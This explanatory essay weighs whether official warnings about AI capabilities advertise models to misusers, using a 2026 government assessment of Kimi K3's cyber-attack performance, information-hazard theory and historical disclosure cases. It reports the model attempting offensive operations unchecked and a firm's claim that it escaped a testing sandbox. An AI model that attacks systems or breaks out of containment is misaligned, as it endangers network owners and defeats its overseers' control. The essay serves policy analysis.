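# Do public warnings about an AI model's dangerous capabilities help those who would misuse it?

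## What an official warning about an AI model says

A capability warning is a public statement, by an official body or a developer, that a particular AI model can do something dangerous. The model might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or it might act without authorisation. In September 2026, for example, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

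Anyone can read these statements, including a misuser, meaning a person, group or state that would use a model to cause deliberate harm. Whether a warning helps a misuser depends a good deal on what it contains, and official warnings differ considerably in their contents.

### How testers find a dangerous capability

A typical warning is based on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can perform or assist with harmful tasks, regardless of what it does in ordinary use. Testers want to know the most a model could do, so when possible they turn off the protections that ordinary customers encounter.

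UK AISI runs two kinds of tests for cyberattacks. The first is a set of narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) used 70 of these, ranging from tasks suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks that require ten or more years of security experience. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network whose weaknesses form a chain, so the model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

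Neither sort measures uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools they have. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it more loosely, as the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows. The comparison with other tools matters because someone who learns from a new model what a search engine or last year's model could have taught them gains almost no uplift. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it, and a cyber range has no human participants. When readers of a warning see that a model reached a certain step, they often conclude that a criminal could now do the same, without noticing that this takes a further judgement.

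Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks meant to stop harmful use. They can be patchy even in models from careful companies. FedScoop reports that the company Scale AI asked about 30 leading models 600 chemistry questions with both innocent and harmful applications. The models mostly answered, even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use.

How much safeguards can do depends on where the model runs. The maker of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters, or weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does), on its own computers, and every request goes through those computers. It can filter requests, ban a customer, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. UK AISI lists benefits of this: data need not leave the user's own machines, no provider can change the model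 without the user's control, and some safety research needs the weights. But once the weights are released, the maker permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but people who have them can often reverse it.

### Two institutes without a veto

AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began there as the US AI Safety Institute. In the autumn of 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's funding.

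Neither institute can block a release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically obliges AI companies to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. The British and American governments have even less leverage over a company in Beijing that is about to give away a model's weights. Publishing their findings is one of the few ways left that they might influence what anyone does.

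AISI cares about open-weight (downloadable) models because their lag behind the best closed models gives defenders what it calls preparation time before similar capabilities circulate without the same safeguards. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A hospital or water company can use that time only if someone tells it about the lag.

Assessing models that have already been released is also a fairly settled practice by now. CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at much greater length in the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Publishing findings about a released model seems easier to justify, since anyone who wants to misuse the model can already test it.

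### The Kimi K3 notice

Moonshot launched its next large model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, a step that could not be undone. On 23 July, four days before that deadline and with the model already in public use, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment is a few screens long and is based on two tests.

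One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model as of June, scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark's most severe outcome lets an attacker run code of their choosing on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on 20 on average.

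The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and a fixed budget of text to process. Here are the results for all the models the institutes compared:

| | Average step reached (of 32) | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
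| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7, for the two most reliable |

The single completion got much of the attention, but one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval). The averages are the better guide. If they cover the same ten attempts, the nine failures stopped at about step 15 on average.

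The institutes concluded from these results that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", given instructions and initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms, and a deliberately built route to the end. They also called the work preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' scores draw on a wider range of tasks.

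About safeguards they were blunter. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests.

The notice was largely reassuring about the model's capabilities and unflattering about its safeguards, so newsrooms could choose which findings to emphasize. Two accurate headlines gave different impressions: Shen's described the model as "well behind" its US rivals, while the trade outlet TechInformed led with the model's one success in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

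The comparison of 17 steps with 28.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because the institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, while customers get them with the safeguards on. It therefore compares what Kimi K3 attempted freely with capabilities the US companies try to keep from the public. A misuser choosing between models would want to know how Kimi K3 compares with the US models as sold, and the institutes published no figure for that. However, GLM-5.2 was already free to download. For someone who had it, Kimi K3 added roughly six steps, from 11 to 17, rather than the full 17.

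### Five kinds of content

The Kimi K3 notice contains at least five kinds of information, which interest different readers. People arguing about whether to publish a warning often treat it all as one kind.

| Kind of content | In the Kimi K3 notice | Readers with the most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: a model can do this at all | An AI model can complete a long simulated network attack | States and rival developers deciding what to build; the public |
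| Strength: how well it does it | Step 17 of 32, one completion in ten, no top-severity exploits | Expert misusers and states weighing it against their present tools; defenders; rival developers |
| Identity: which model does it | Kimi K3, by name | Novice misusers looking for a tool; organisations that run the model |
| Safeguards: how easily it will help | They did not prevent the attempts | Novice misusers; the developer; the public |
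| Method: how testers got the result | Names of the tests, budgets, number of attempts, missing defences | Researchers checking the result; rival developers; expert misusers, if it includes working techniques |

By July, four closed-weight models had already completed the same range, as the institutes noted, so no government or laboratory needed Kimi K3 to learn that a model could do this.

Nearly everyone can use information about a model's strength, including people with opposing aims. An under-resourced organisation can learn from the finding about small, weakly defended systems that it is the likely victim. An attacker can learn roughly where to aim, though attackers probably know already that weak networks are easier targets. Competitors also study these figures. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that AISI's figures on open-weight models meant the gap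 was shrinking between the most capable models whose developers control access and the most capable ones that anyone can copy. Others use scores to infer how a rival built its model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks and mathematics, compared with its strong results elsewhere, might point to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more capable one.

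The main concern is a warning that gives both a model's identity and the state of its safeguards, because a novice can learn from the two together which model will help. An expert can find this out by trying several models in an afternoon, but a novice may not know where to start, and a government press notice that names a model provides a starting point. The same two facts also matter to the many legitimate users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company that has built a product on Kimi K3 has good reason to want to know that the model will attempt an attack when told to. The institutes named no US comparison model in the text, an asymmetry that Shen's article noted, although AISI's blog had already named GPT-5.5 as a model that completed one of its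 simulated attacks.

The public finding that Moonshot's filters did not stop the testers is still of some use to novice misusers, even though the weights are out. CAISI (2026) wrote in its summary on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is hard to host. According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, the weights alone should take up about 1.4 terabytes, and running them requires a serious server with many graphics processors. A state or a well-funded group can manage that, but a novice will mostly use a hosted service, where the host's filters still apply. The finding also helps Moonshot, which can tighten its own service at any time.

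The notice gives few details about method, the kind of content most likely to do direct harm. It describes the test conditions well enough for a specialist to judge them, but contains no prompts, transcripts or account of how any attack worked.

### After the weights came out

In early August, a private American firm, Frontier Security, said that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. AISI had designed the sandbox, but the finding was the firm's own. In Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the firm's chief executive said that the public model lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". This statement identifies the model, calls it capable and says its safeguards are weak, with none of the institutes' qualifications. It reads far more like an advertisement than anything in the official notice. Business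 Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that the firm's researchers also cautioned that "adversarial actors" could use the model. Neither article describes anyone using it in an attack, but that is weak evidence of safety, since Moonshot released the weights and nobody can monitor privately hosted copies.

The preliminary notice from July, which the two institutes updated on 12 August, seems to be the last public statement from either government on what Kimi K3 can do in a cyberattack. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no such assessment. A letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI cited the notice on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). By then Congress had begun asking why CAISI no longer made its reports public, and in November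 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader.

Moonshot changed course somewhat in October, when it announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the new model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor, and no outsider has verified the numbers. The article does not link the change to the July notice. Leaving data out of training has an advantage over a filter because the effect carries over to downloaded copies, though how long it lasts there is uncertain. UK AISI studied the same technique in open-weight protein models and found it effective but not necessarily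 durable once somebody trains the model further.

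## The argument that warnings advertise, premise by premise

Critics say that notices like the one on Kimi K3 are free advertising for a dangerous product. The general worry is older than the models. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named it and classified its types. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excludes false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious.

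### What a warning gives away

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed. Four of these forms matter here, and a household with a locked biscuit tin on a high shelf gives a harmless example of each.

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination that opens the tin.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. One child remarks that people can stand on chairs, and the others work out the rest.
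- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people could already have noticed. The tin has stood in plain view all week when a parent announces that nobody may touch it.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. The same announcement gives away that the parent cannot watch the kitchen.

The attention hazard is the least intuitive of these, because the information is already public. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and has to search for a good one. Anyone who points out the most promising options does part of the search for him. So the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

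The Kimi K3 notice was mostly an attention hazard. The news that an AI model can complete a long network attack would once have been an idea hazard, but four other models had already done it. The notice also showed that the two institutes could not stop the release, which was already public knowledge. Many readers learned from it that Kimi K3 was a fairly strong model that would attempt attacks when told to, but anyone could have found that out by using the model, which had been available for a week.

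A warning becomes a data hazard only when it includes methods. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, identifies two kinds of information hazard in AI: techniques for getting past safeguards, and what he calls capability keys, which bring out unexpected abilities in a model without much extra computing power. A misuser could apply either directly, and Kembery does not list a model's name among the hazards.

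It is also missing from a more prominent list. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for dangerous-capability evaluations and then lists ways they could backfire. Published results might show that a new offensive technology works, and so spur investment in weapons programmes or cyberattacks. The paper repeats a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. Other developers could train models on the test questions. Testers' techniques for drawing out a capability could help a bad actor do the same with a similar model, especially if the techniques took expertise or creativity to find. And a model that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous is itself a hazard.

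The first of these is an idea hazard, and the rest are close to data hazards. Shevlane and colleagues do not discuss people using warnings to choose which model to misuse, perhaps because there were hardly any dangerous models to choose from in 2023. They advise caution about sharing results but do not conclude that testers should keep quiet, and they recommend that developers consider reporting results to regulators, outside researchers or the public.

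### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that warnings advertise goes like this:

1. Some misusers do not know that a model has the capability, or they doubt it.
2. They hear the warning and believe it.
3. They can get the model in a usable form.
4. It gives them real uplift.
5. The harm this adds is greater than the harm the warning prevents.

The first four premises multiply. The number of extra successful attacks to expect from a warning is roughly

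misusers × share unaware × share of those who hear and believe it × share of those who get the model × rise in each one's chance of success.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 would-be misusers don't know about the capability. Of those, 20 hear the warning and believe it, and 10 of them get the model, which raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points. The warning therefore adds 0.2 successful attacks on average. That increase would be tolerable for website defacement but appalling for attacks that cause a pandemic.

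So the total can be small even if each premise is plausible, and it is zero if any premise fails outright. But simply multiplying the premises is flawed, because the people who do not know about a capability are not a random sample of misusers. This matters a good deal for the first premise.

### "They already know"

The usual defence of publication is that serious attackers follow new models closely, developers announce benchmark scores at every launch, and anyone can test a model that is on sale.

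*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies Bostrom's idea to biological research and suggests that the defence "they already know" works for some misusers but not others. If the threat comes from a few sophisticated actors, researchers can share easily discovered information widely, because good actors benefit and bad ones already know it or soon will. If the threat comes from large numbers of unsophisticated people, publicising even an easily discovered fact is risky, since many of them would never have discovered it alone. Lewis and colleagues also note that only something like a state can use nuclear know-how, while one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. By that reasoning, the defence is stronger for warnings that mainly interest states than for warnings about ordinary cybercrime.

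Bostrom adds that people can know a fact without attending to it. He writes that further discussion of an idea that is already public can still do harm, because it makes the idea more salient. Lewis and colleagues give historical examples, including al-Qaeda, which they say started its biological programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

A better version of the objection is that people who haven't noticed what AI models can do are mostly the people who could do the least with one. The group that is uninformed enough to learn from a warning and capable enough to act on it may therefore be very small. But this objection weakens as models improve, because a model that can run most of an attack by itself lowers the skill its user needs, so the group grows.

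What the misuser doesn't know also matters. By 2026 hardly anyone interested in crime needs a government to tell them that AI models can help, but knowing which model to use is harder. Scale AI's chemistry test alone covered about 30 leading models, and a novice who picks the most capable one will probably choose a closed-weight model with filters and a company monitoring its use. The Kimi K3 notice identified a specific model and named none of its US rivals, so considered purely as advertising, it promoted a model that was weaker than those rivals but had fewer restrictions.

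### Hearing it and believing it

Few would-be criminals read the website of an American standards agency, but they may read the news. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* has a reassuring headline, but its second paragraph ranks Kimi K3 first among open-weight models and reports that it assisted with offensive operations "without pushback". The article mentions only near the end that the simulated network had no active defenders, so a hurried reader would learn the model's rank and its compliance but miss this caveat.

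Whether a would-be misuser believes a warning depends partly on its source, and official sources have a credibility that others lack. People who sell hacking tools have reason to exaggerate, as do companies launching a model. A government institute employs specialists, sells nothing and can afford tests that a lone misuser could not easily repeat. The Decoder reports that each model in the network simulation could process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models work in. A misuser who doubted earlier boasts about a model now has a careful, independent evaluation of it for free.

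But anyone who trusts the finding has reason to believe all of it, including the failures that UK AISI and CAISI recorded on browser exploits and in most of the simulated attacks. An official warning that reports such failures, as advertisements seldom do, may put off some misusers, who could sensibly decide the model was not worth the trouble.

How much this helps depends on how selectively people read. A misuser who wants a willing assistant will care more about the safeguards than about a benchmark on browser flaws. He may also suspect that an American agency has its own reasons for criticising a Chinese model, but he can check the criticism by trying the model, so his suspicion does not protect anyone for long.

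### Getting the model in a usable form

The institutes test unfiltered versions of commercial models. Customers cannot buy these versions, so a misuser who seeks out a model after reading a warning about it usually gets a less helpful version than the one the warning described.

The misuser is also watched. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that a company which controls access to its model can monitor requests directly, whereas investigators studying how people use a downloaded model have to rely on sources such as leaked chat logs and criminal forums. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.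 One could even argue that a warning about a well-monitored model does some good by drawing misusers to a place where somebody will notice them.

That is too optimistic as a general defence. The people in the Anthropic case had used Claude before the company banned them, and Goldstein and Sastry observed in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular misuses. The defence is not available for downloaded open-weight models, so the hardware is the main obstacle there.

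### More than they had before

Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions: whether a system can serve a harmful purpose, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way. A warning usually covers the first question and part of the second. They argue that misusers are unlikely to choose a model that adds nothing to their other tools, and that misusers will also care about its cost, reliability and ease of use.

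Their example is an MIT exercise, described in a June 2023 preprint, in which students used a chatbot to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbot suggested four and gave advice on producing them. The preprint got a lot of attention from policymakers and the press. The exercise did not test whether the students could have done as well with a search engine, and later studies that made this kind of comparison had more mixed results. Shevlane and colleagues also note that extreme harm is hard to cause, and that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause it.

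How much harm a warning does by reaching a misuser depends on the difference between the model it names and whatever they would have used without the warning. For someone who would otherwise have downloaded GLM-5.2, the relevant difference is only Kimi K3's six-step lead over that model.

Some observers doubted that Kimi K3 would be much help to people who wanted to misuse it. A week after the launch, a Semafor column, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, said that Chinese open models did not yet appear capable of doing much damage, and that Kimi K3 used far more tokens than its American counterparts.

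People who publish warnings cannot rely too heavily on this objection, because if a model gives misusers no uplift, there is little to warn anyone about. A warning is useful to potential victims because of the same capability that makes it useful to a misuser, so a publisher who plays down the fourth premise also plays down the benefits of warning that count against the fifth.

The only way to avoid this problem is to warn early. A finding that freely available models are approaching a dangerous level gives defenders time while misusers still have little to gain. The Semafor columnist also favors early action, and thinks that banning open models would be futile and that the sensible course is to prepare now for stronger ones. But early warnings are also the easiest to dismiss, because nothing bad has happened yet.

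### Set against what the warning prevents

Bostrom did not recommend secrecy in his paper, though it is a common source for arguments against publishing. He catalogued the hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

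Lewis and colleagues describe a case where caution went wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed, but this also meant that few laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had excluded the researchers who could have shown that the alarm was exaggerated. Capability findings may be open to the same error, because one completion in ten attempts is weak evidence and other researchers cannot correct the result if it is withheld from them.

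Their contrasting case is mousepox. In 2001, Australian researchers found that a mouse virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice, and publication raised fears that someone could do something similar with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needs a stronger justification in this case, because the worst outcome would be a catastrophe for civilisation and the mousepox paper gave bad actors more of what they would need. Some experts still thought the paper was useful, because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

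They conclude from such cases that the test is how much the information helps each side, given the worst plausible outcome, and that uncertainty should usually count in favour of caution. If that is right, a warning that a model can break into a badly defended company network should be treated differently from a warning that a model can help make a pandemic pathogen, even if the two press notices look similar.

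Keeping quiet also leaves people with no bad intentions uninformed. Lewis and colleagues list accidental misuse among the risks of secrecy, and some capability warnings concern models that act without authorisation, which ordinary customers most need to know about. Attempts at secrecy can also attract the attention they are meant to prevent. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

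### Three thought cases

How well the premises hold depends on who controls the model. The table shows this for a misuser who reads a warning that names a model but describes no methods.

| Premise | Unreleased model, held by its maker | Safeguarded commercial model | Open-weight model with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some do not know | Holds for nearly everyone | Holds for some novices | Holds for some novices |
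| 2. They hear and believe it | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| 3. They can get it in usable form | Fails | Mostly fails | Holds, if they have the hardware |
| 4. It gives real uplift | Does not arise | Small while safeguards work | Depends on the other free models |
| 5. Added harm exceeds harm prevented | Fails, for misuse of this model | Probably fails | Open |

Suppose first that a developer announces that a model it has not released can carry out serious attacks. Almost nobody outside the company knew this, so the first premise is stronger here than in the other two cases. But misusers can't act on the warning unless they steal the model. States with skilled hackers do learn which company's weights are worth stealing, and rival developers learn what they might build. These dangers are real, but they differ from the one the argument describes. Withholding the model also protects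 against misuse only until the company releases it, and readers will still remember the warning then.

Now suppose the model is sold with good safeguards. A misuser reads that it did alarmingly well in a government test and opens an account, but filters that the testers had switched off block his requests. The third premise mostly fails, because he can use the model but not its dangerous capability, and the company now has a record of what he asked for. A warning that the safeguards themselves are easy to defeat could do damage, because it would advertise the model to misusers for as long as it stayed true. But the maker can fix the weakness or close accounts, and a public warning gives it a strong reason to act quickly.

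The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Once the weights are released, the third premise holds permanently for anyone with the hardware to run them. The argument then depends on the fourth and fifth premises. The fourth fails if equally capable models are already freely available. If they are not, only the fifth remains in question, and the balance there is hard to judge because the people at risk also need the warning most when nobody can withdraw the model.

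For a model like Kimi K3, the argument is weak for most actual misusers even before the fifth premise. The first premise fails for an expert, who already knew about the leading open-weight model before the warning. The third mostly fails for a novice, who has to use a hosted service with its filters. That leaves misusers who have access to a powerful server and the skill to set it up, but who hadn't heard of the best free model available. There are probably few such people, though there would be many more if a model of the same ability ran on a laptop.

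## Evidence from terrorism, software flaws and drug alerts

Whether publicity leads people to misuse something is a factual question that arose long before AI models. Officials have warned about germ weapons, engineers have argued over whether to publish flaws in locks and software, and health departments have issued alerts about unusually strong drugs. The evidence from these cases is uneven, and the most worrying piece is a single message.

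### The message from Kabul

Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001, bought two used computers to replace a smashed laptop. As ArtsJournal (2004) retells his account, a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the desktop's main user. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer.

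One of the files was a message of 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, who ranked third in the organisation. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* identifies al-Zawahiri only as its apparent author. The Combating Terrorism Center (2010) at West Point reproduces part of the text. The writer describes a book on biological and chemical weapons that he has nearly finished, and remarks that the enemy began thinking about such weapons before the First World War. He then admits that his own side noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them", because the enemy kept voicing concern about how easily people could make them.

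The message is an unusually clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies the previous August, so it had both the motive and the organisation for mass murder. Al-Zawahiri was the sort of person one would expect to have "already known", but by his own account he hadn't. The message is also the best evidence for Lewis and colleagues' claim that American worry about bioterrorism started al-Qaeda's programme.

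Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, argues in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a US Army War College monograph, that American officials had systematically exaggerated the danger for a decade. He calls this exaggeration "almost certainly the single greatest factor in provoking interest" in biological weapons among terrorist groups. One official he blames is William Cohen, then defence secretary, who appeared on national television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar standing in for anthrax and greatly overstated what that amount could do to Washington.

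The link to Cohen is weak. Leitenberg supports it with a personal communication and a reference to his own earlier book. The message came seventeen months after the broadcast, and the passage he quotes mentions repeated expressions of concern without naming an official or a programme. The public warnings of those years as a whole are probably a better explanation than Cohen's broadcast alone.

Al-Zawahiri's words also shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. He was writing to a colleague a month before the two of them set up a weapons programme, and "even our enemies are afraid of these" is a good argument for starting one. He also can't have been quite as unaware as he claims, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had made news worldwide. American officials seem to have added the idea that weapons of this kind were easy to make.

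That idea was wrong, which makes the message harder to use as evidence against warnings in general. Leitenberg objects only to inflated warnings, and he lists assessments from the same years that explained how difficult such weapons were to produce. An al-Qaeda leader who had read those might have been much less interested. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the inflated warnings may not strictly qualify, even though they are the most famous example.

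Other groups had pursued biological weapons with less prompting. The Rajneesh cult in the United States cultured salmonella in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo worked on two biological agents between 1990 and 1994. Both efforts came before the heaviest publicity, which Leitenberg places between 1995 and 2001. So publicity isn't necessary to interest a group in biological weapons, even if it was enough in al-Qaeda's case.

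### What al-Qaeda managed to do

The Combating Terrorism Center reports that al-Zawahiri and Atef began their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They code-named it al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt. Leitenberg, using declassified documents and accounts of interrogations, describes a programme that mostly failed. After several months, al-Zawahiri considered the early work "wasted effort and money" and decided that the group needed a specialist.

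It found two people. A Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate collected scientific papers and drew up lists of equipment, but refused to do any laboratory work. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree from a university in California, spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar airport. According to Leitenberg, he never obtained a strain that causes disease. By the end of that year, Malaysian authorities had arrested him and American forces had overrun the site.

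Some assessments rate al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme more highly. A presidential commission on American intelligence concluded in March 2005 that it had been more advanced than analysts believed before the war. The commission cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, though it had doubts about their reliability. When Leitenberg asked one of its members whether the claims deserved more trust than earlier ones about Iraq's biological weapons, the member said they did not. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* is less sceptical than Leitenberg, and credits the programme with developing several agents. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, however, so the dispute is about how far an unfinished programme got.

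The publicity did attract al-Qaeda's interest, as the argument that warnings advertise would predict. The group had its leaders' attention, some money and a building, but lacked the material and skill to succeed. This is only partly comforting today, because people fear that an AI model might supply the skill.

The exaggeration misled defenders too. Leitenberg reports that the director of the World Trade Center had bought protective suits and training for his security staff before September 2001 because advisers kept telling him the coming threat was chemical and biological.

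### The quarrel over locks

Since at least the 1850s, people have defended discussing security flaws in public by arguing that criminals already know about them. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American lock salesman, came to London around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851 and picked the two most respected locks in Britain, the Chubb detector lock and the Bramah lock. Newspapers followed every stage, and people asked whether anyone should discuss the weaknesses of locks in public, since thieves could read about them too.

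*Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), by Hobbs and George Dodd, gives the classic reply that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them", and knew a good deal about picking locks long before locksmiths began discussing it among themselves. A cybersecurity blog at New York University still reprints the passage. But the book was not neutral, since Hobbs sold locks that competed with the ones he had picked.

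George Price thought Hobbs had done real damage. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, he wrote that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people had noticed, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". Hobbs then "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", Price wrote, provided the lock-picker had the right tools and fingers.

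This objection is stronger than it may look. Hobbs and Dodd treat public knowledge and criminals' knowledge as much the same, while Price gave the example of a technique that was in a famous reference work for two decades without causing trouble. But neither passage cites a burglary as evidence, and few burglars may have had the manual skill required.

Price reproduces an account of how Bramah responded by refitting its challenge lock with the firm's latest improvements and putting it back on display. The lock that Hobbs opened lacked these improvements because it had been in the window for so long. Anyone who bought a new Bramah lock after 1851 therefore gained from the episode, but people with old ones still had locks whose weakness had been reported in the newspapers.

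### Counting attacks on software

Software has the same problem, but attacks on software leave records that researchers can count. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the maker didn't intend, and a patch is an update that removes it. Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish it at once or tell the maker first, often with a deadline for making it public. An attacker may already have found it. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the public doesn't yet know about.

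*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) was an early attempt to measure how publishing software flaws affects attacks. It used data from the Honeynet Project, whose members set up decoy computers and record what attackers do to them. The paper compared flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, and public and patched. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a patch appeared for a previously unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

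A patch discloses the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, find what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Decoys give only limited evidence of such attacks, because they record attempts, most of which would fail against an updated machine, and are bad at detecting attackers who target one particular victim.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, both researchers at the security company Symantec, used records of when files first appeared on 11 million real computers whose owners had agreed to share this data. They took malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities and checked which files had been circulating before the vulnerability became public. They found 18 such "zero-day" attacks between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that had not previously been detected.

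The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* reports a range of 19 days to 30 months. Once a flaw was public, the volume of attacks on it rose by a factor of as much as 100,000, The Register (2012) reported.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these numbers. Some rogues knew about the flaws for ten months on average, while the people they were attacking did not. But if all the rogues had known, attacks could not have increased anything like a hundred-thousandfold after publication. A few skilled groups keep a valuable flaw to themselves and use it sparingly, while many more attackers use whatever becomes public. Lewis and colleagues drew the same distinction between sophisticated and unsophisticated actors in biology, and the software data support it.

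However, this figure is the largest increase in a sample of 18 flaws, and it started from a tiny number of attacks because zero-day attackers aim at few targets. Some of the later attacks may have come from the original group, exploiting the flaw as much as it could before everybody patched it. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, so it can't show what happens when someone publishes a flaw that no attacker has found.

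### Faster attacks, and faster patches

Finding the best way to disclose software flaws requires comparing flaws that became public in different ways, because a count of attacks before and after disclosure doesn't show which way is better. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on vulnerabilities that went through full disclosure, where everyone learns of the flaw immediately, with attacks on those that went through limited disclosure, where the details first go to people who can fix it.

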